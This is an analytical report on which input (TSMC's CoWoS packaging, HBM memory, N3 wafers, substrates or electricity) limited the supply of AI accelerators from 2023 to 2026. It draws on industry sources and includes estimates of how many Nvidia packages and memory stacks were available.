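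By late 2026 the gap was at least as large. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It also said its DRAM (the type of memory used in HBM and in most computers' main memory), including HBM, was "effectively sold out" through 2029. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), Samsung had sold all its HBM4 for 2027 and expected the memory shortage to get worse that year.

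Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than 50% of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the company's claim, which it qualifies with "effectively", depends on deals still under discussion. The existing agreements usually run for five years and require safeguards such as deposits, so they are much firmer than a forecast. Requests for twice the available supply are weaker evidence, because in a shortage buyers have good reason to ask for more than they need, or to ask two makers for the same memory.

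All of these statements come from companies that gain when buyers worry about running out. Prices are better evidence. In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might not get supply even at those prices (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Intel has no reason to exaggerate this, since expensive memory makes computers with its processors harder to sell. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts worldwide DRAM revenue at more than $192 billion in the third quarter.

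### Why supply grows slowly

The analyst Jim Handy, quoted in iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*, says a wafer of HBM yields only a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of standard memory. The density of SK Hynix's chips implies a "little over half", but Handy presumably also accounts for chips lost in production and stacking.

On Handy's figure, moving 10% of the world's DRAM wafers from ordinary memory to HBM would remove 10 units of ordinary memory and add about 3.3 units of HBM. Total output would fall by nearly 7% even though factories processed as many wafers as before. This is one reason a boom in AI accelerators can raise laptop prices.

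The makers could avoid the trade-off by building more factories, but Handy says a new one takes roughly two years even on an aggressive schedule, and that the industry had built hardly any in more than a decade. Micron's first new plant in Idaho will start processing wafers around mid-2027. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and aims to open the first cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) at its Yongin site in February 2027, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. SK Hynix's next two projects, one of them in Indiana, are due in 2028 or 2029. New HBM must then pass each customer's tests, which can take a long time, as it did for Samsung's HBM3E.

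Some of the slowness is deliberate. Memory makers have often built too much in good years and lost money afterwards. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new factories early, but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This lets it expand faster if the boom lasts, but a new building doesn't guarantee more memory.

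Ordinary memory now competes with HBM for wafers much more strongly than it did in 2024. When Nvidia's approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 was delayed in 2026, the company moved some capacity to ordinary memory for servers and mobile devices, according to TrendForce. It could do so without much loss. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) puts SK Hynix's third-quarter DRAM revenue at $55.3 billion, so Bernstein's figure of $7.6 billion for HBM would be only about 14% of the total. Bernstein had put the proportion above 40% in early 2025. HBM sales were still growing, but the price of other DRAM had risen much faster.

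That weakens the old assumption that memory makers will always favour HBM because it earns more per wafer. Accelerator companies may have to pay more to keep those wafers. TrendForce expects contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 to rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for all DRAM including HBM, which suggests that HBM prices are now rising faster than those of ordinary DRAM.

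## Did packaging and memory really limit the supply of AI computing power?

Packaging was very probably the tightest limit on the supply of AI accelerators from 2023 until early 2025, and HBM took its place during 2025. Memory was still short in 2026, as were the 3-nanometre (N3) wafers TSMC uses for many new AI processors, but by then CoWoS supply had come close to demand. Nystedt's packaging posts of December 2025 and July 2026 therefore describe a real shortage, but probably not the tightest one at the time.

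### Packaging came first

In August 2023 Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, said that the shortage of Nvidia's accelerators (GPUs) did not come from misjudged demand or from TSMC's wafer production. The main bottleneck was packaging, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). A month later TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei, "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," as AnandTech reported. TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half.

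Nvidia bought both wafers and packaging from TSMC, so the two companies were well placed to know which ran out first. Liu's forecast also held up. A year and a half from his remarks was March 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% in the second quarter.

Outside packaging firms could have made up the shortfall sooner, but they had little reason to take the risk. A firm that ruins an ordinary package loses one chip, while one that ruins a package with four processor chips and eight HBM stacks can lose hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of parts. AnandTech noted that the margins on this work were not large.

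Memory supply looks less tight in the same period, though the evidence is weaker. The four companies used only 64% to 68% of the world's HBM by value during 2024. Much of the rest went to China, where companies were stockpiling before US export controls took effect at the end of the year. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December. But Epoch AI assumes these were mostly HBM2E, an old generation that would have been useless for Nvidia's latest accelerators. So the newest HBM may have been much scarcer than HBM as a whole.

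### Did TSMC have idle packaging lines in 2025?

Two reports in 2025 suggested that TSMC had more packaging capacity than it needed. In January, Nvidia's share price fell on rumours that it had cut its CoWoS orders because of weak demand. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s CEO Jensen Huang Addresses CoWoS Order Cut Rumors* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied the cut and said Nvidia was moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

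Huang had an interest in denying the rumour, but Epoch AI's estimates support his denial. They show that Nvidia's use of CoWoS doubled in 2025, from 187,000 wafers in 2024. The rumour may have started with a supplier that saw Nvidia reduce its CoWoS-S orders, didn't see the new CoWoS-L orders, and took the change for an overall cut.

The August report is harder to dismiss. Chen and Chen wrote in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* that TSMC was reportedly using just 60% of its CoWoS capacity. Their supply chain sources suggested that TSMC had expanded faster than demand, or that Nvidia and others had temporarily adjusted their orders. TSMC also appeared to be holding back on new packaging equipment.

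A figure of 60% is probably too low for CoWoS as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers alone used 86% of the capacity in that quarter. It also notes industry reports that CoWoS-S stocks were building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed tight. The 60% figure could therefore be about right for the older lines, or for a total that included new lines not yet in full production. In July 2025 an analyst asked C.C. Wei, who had succeeded Liu as chairman, whether CoWoS supply and demand would be in balance in 2026. Wei rejected the word "balance" and said TSMC was still trying to "narrow the gap", according to the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). By December, suppliers were reporting higher expansion targets again.

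Still, some slack in packaging fits the rest of the evidence, because memory was becoming scarcer. The four designers' share of HBM rose to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and to 97% in the fourth. Their share of CoWoS in that fourth quarter was 84%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that memory had become the bottleneck. US export controls had removed most Chinese demand, but the American companies were switching to accelerators that need far more memory. Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200.

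These percentages are less exact than they look. The fourth-quarter HBM figure depends heavily on when Nvidia bought the memory in its year-end stock. The 16% of CoWoS capacity that the four companies did not use includes capacity used by other customers as well as idle machines. Epoch AI has also published a calculation with a different production window, which puts the four companies' share of both inputs above 90% for 2025. The limit therefore probably moved from packaging to memory, but the exact quarter is uncertain.

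Processor wafers were a less strict limit in both years. The four designers used only about a tenth of the world's most advanced wafers, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. They could not get more CoWoS this way because AI companies were already buying nearly all of it.

### Several shortages at once in 2026

That changed when the main accelerator designs moved to the N3 process at about the same time. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (March 2026) called N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory next. They expected AI chips to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At that share, AI companies would have few other customers left to outbid.

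They also estimated that if AI chip companies outbid smartphone companies for a quarter of their 2026 N3 wafers, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 accelerators. Those chips would still need memory and packaging.

Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing", but said it would never be plentiful because TSMC gains nothing from packaging capacity beyond what its wafers can fill. If TSMC plans wafer and packaging capacity together, both should look nearly full all the time, whichever one is limiting supply.

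In July 2026, Wei said CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about EMIB, Intel's rival packaging method, and had good reason to stress demand for TSMC's. Less than a month later, TSMC's packaging chief, Jun He, said supply was very close to demand but did not yet fully meet it. The two statements are compatible, since even a small gap leaves some customers without enough capacity.

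He also said that the shortage of package substrates might be second only to memory in the coming years, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory* (2026). Customers had begun buying substrates that expand and bend differently with heat from several makers, which made consistent packaging harder. His warning matters more than most because he ranks two inputs made by other companies as tighter constraints than TSMC's own packaging, though TSMC also benefits if customers blame other suppliers.

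Other observers disagreed about the order. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from mid-2026, argued that the binding constraint had moved from packaging to HBM allocation. TrendForce wrote in April of a severe packaging shortage that would begin to ease only slightly by 2027. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply.

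Different companies may have faced different limits, which would explain part of the disagreement. TrendForce reports that Nvidia noticed the shortages early and secured wafers, packaging, substrates and memory in advance, while Google was late to secure some components and could not grow as fast as demand allowed. Nvidia's limit might be the memory for Rubin, and Google's might be a substrate or a special kind of glass fibre.

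| Period | Most likely binding constraint | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | CoWoS | Liu and Boyle; the four designers used nearly all capacity by late 2024 | The newest HBM may also have been scarce |
| Rest of 2025 | HBM | The four designers' share of HBM reached 97%, while CoWoS eased | Quarterly figures depend on assumptions about stocks |
| 2026 | N3 wafers or HBM, depending on the company | Chiam and colleagues; Jun He's ranking | Wei and TrendForce still described CoWoS as very short |

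### Were chips or electricity the bottleneck?

All three inputs could matter less if buyers lacked the electricity to run their accelerators. In January 2026, Wei said he had asked the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips about power. They told him they had started working on it five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Wei said TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

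This is useful evidence because Wei was deciding whether to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity that year, and would have lost a great deal by misjudging demand. But it is second-hand, and it comes from cloud companies that had planned unusually far ahead. A newer company with no power contracts might have given Wei a different answer. Elon Musk named both chips and electricity as main concerns at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, according to *Elon Musk Floats 'Terafab' as Tesla's Next Big AI Chip Bet* (Ticong, 2025). Chiam and colleagues also count data centres and power among the major constraints.

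In June, Wei listed power among the bottlenecks alongside chips, which is the best evidence against his January statement. Chip supply probably limited how many accelerators were available in 2025 and early 2026, while a lack of power delayed some buyers in switching theirs on.

### From wafers to accelerators

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nystedt quoted Huang as saying this meant 4 to 5 million GPUs, about as many as Nvidia would ship in 2025. TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs* gives the same figures from Huang's CNBC interview. We can use the binding-constraint formula to test whether TSMC had the capacity to package that many GPUs.

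Under the straight-line assumption used earlier, TSMC could process about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. If Nvidia got half of that capacity, the low end of "over half", it got about 322,500 wafers.

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. A Blackwell package has two processor chips of about 26 by 33 millimetres, with four HBM stacks on either side. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each stack, so the interposer is roughly 52 by 55 millimetres, and 16 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer in a regular grid. This estimate assumes a 95% yield, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S but may be slightly high for CoWoS-L in 2025. Multiplying 322,500 wafers by 16 packages and 0.95 gives about 4.9 million packages.

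For memory, Epoch AI cites Micron's estimate that the HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025 and TrendForce's estimate that Nvidia accounted for 68% of it. Together these imply that Nvidia spent $23.8 billion, which would buy almost 1.6 billion gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. Each of the eight stacks holds 24 gigabytes in the B200 and 36 in the B300.

| Input in 2025 | Nvidia's estimated supply | Accelerators it allows |
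|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 322,500 wafers | 4.9 million |
| HBM, if every accelerator is a B200 | 66 million stacks | 8.3 million |
| HBM, if every accelerator is a B300 | 44 million stacks | 5.5 million |

Moving from the B200 to the B300 cuts the memory limit by a third, bringing it close to the packaging limit. That fits the shift in the main constraint from packaging to memory as B300 production grew. But HBM prices are too uncertain to tell from this calculation which of the two actually limited supply. If Nvidia paid more than about $17 per gigabyte, memory would be the tighter limit in a year when it produced only B300s.

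The packaging result agrees well with Huang's 4 to 5 million, and even better after allowing for the roughly eight weeks between packaging and shipment. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 wafers were available for chips shipped in 2025, and half of those would yield 4.4 to 4.8 million packages. This could be too low, because Nvidia's older Hopper accelerators are smaller, so more of them fit on a wafer, and because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share of capacity at 59% rather than half. It could also be too high, because Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of the year, which had used packaging capacity without being shipped.

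The comparison works only if Huang's "GPU" means a whole package, not one of the two processor chips inside it. He has used the word both ways. In October 2025 he said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). Epoch AI explains that he was counting chips, so the total was 3 million packages. His September figure was almost certainly in packages, because a 2025 total of 4 to 5 million chips would have been smaller than Nvidia's Blackwell shipments alone.

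The 20 million GPUs that Huang expected Nvidia to ship across Blackwell and Rubin are presumably 10 million packages. Readers who miss this when comparing the two statements could be wrong by a factor of two.

Huang's ratio is 2.0 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, presumably including its share of cooling and other equipment. That ratio doesn't hold for every generation. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, about a later OpenAI site, equates 4.25 gigawatts with about 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power only about 3.5 million GPUs.

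### What scarcity meant for buyers

The OpenAI deal shows how large a single customer's plans had become. In January 2026, all the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks worldwide needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Only the first gigawatt of the deal was due in the second half of 2026, so the letter of intent did not take a whole year's output from other buyers. But commitments this large help a supplier plan and put smaller buyers further back in the queue.

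Early bookings favoured the largest chip designer in the same way. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, as its spending on memory nearly tripled while the market doubled. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and even for the lithography machines inside them, which a start-up designing its own accelerator can't match.

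Buyers who rent computing power also faced the shortage. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist GPU cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found everything already taken. Rental prices were rising even for Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had also said in late 2025 that demand for their AI services exceeded capacity, so they were presumably losing sales.

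Stratechery blames TSMC's caution for this. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, while its customers' customers were raising theirs. A chipmaker that builds too much must pay for the excess factories, but if it builds too little, other companies lose most of the revenue. Stratechery argues that only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk.

Wei said a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so spending in 2026 would add almost no wafer capacity that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. Packaging lines are quicker to add, and TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity three years in a row. This difference in speed probably explains why the bottleneck moved from packaging to wafers and memory.

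Nystedt has mostly left others to judge whether packaging and memory limited the supply of computing power. In October 2025 he relayed a media report, copied by AI Gossip, that four Taiwanese makers of AI servers had record revenue in September or the third quarter. Quarterly revenue rose 173% at Wiwynn and 108% at Wistron, but only 17% at Quanta and 8% at Inventec. The post doesn't cover chip supply, but the figures show that server revenue can grow very fast even while chip supply limits it. Accelerators were scarce because demand grew even faster. Revenue is only a rough guide to computing power, though, since it also rises when each server costs more.

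Nystedt also posted about Musk's chip needs in November 2025. Musk concluded that existing suppliers could not expand fast enough. In March 2026 he said of Terafab, his planned chip factory, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," as Fortune (2026) reported. He wanted chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing power a year on Earth, and eventually a terawatt in space. By Huang's ratio, the amount for Earth alone is 10 to 20 times what Nvidia shipped in 2025, so it reflects Musk's ambition more than any shortage in the market.

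Musk also needs people who know how to package chips. In April 2026 Nystedt relayed a report, again copied by AI Gossip, that Musk had hired TSMC engineers for advanced packaging work in Texas and was now hiring for Terafab. According to Molla's *TSMC CEO on Tesla and Intel's Terafab*, Wei said of the project that "there are no shortcuts".
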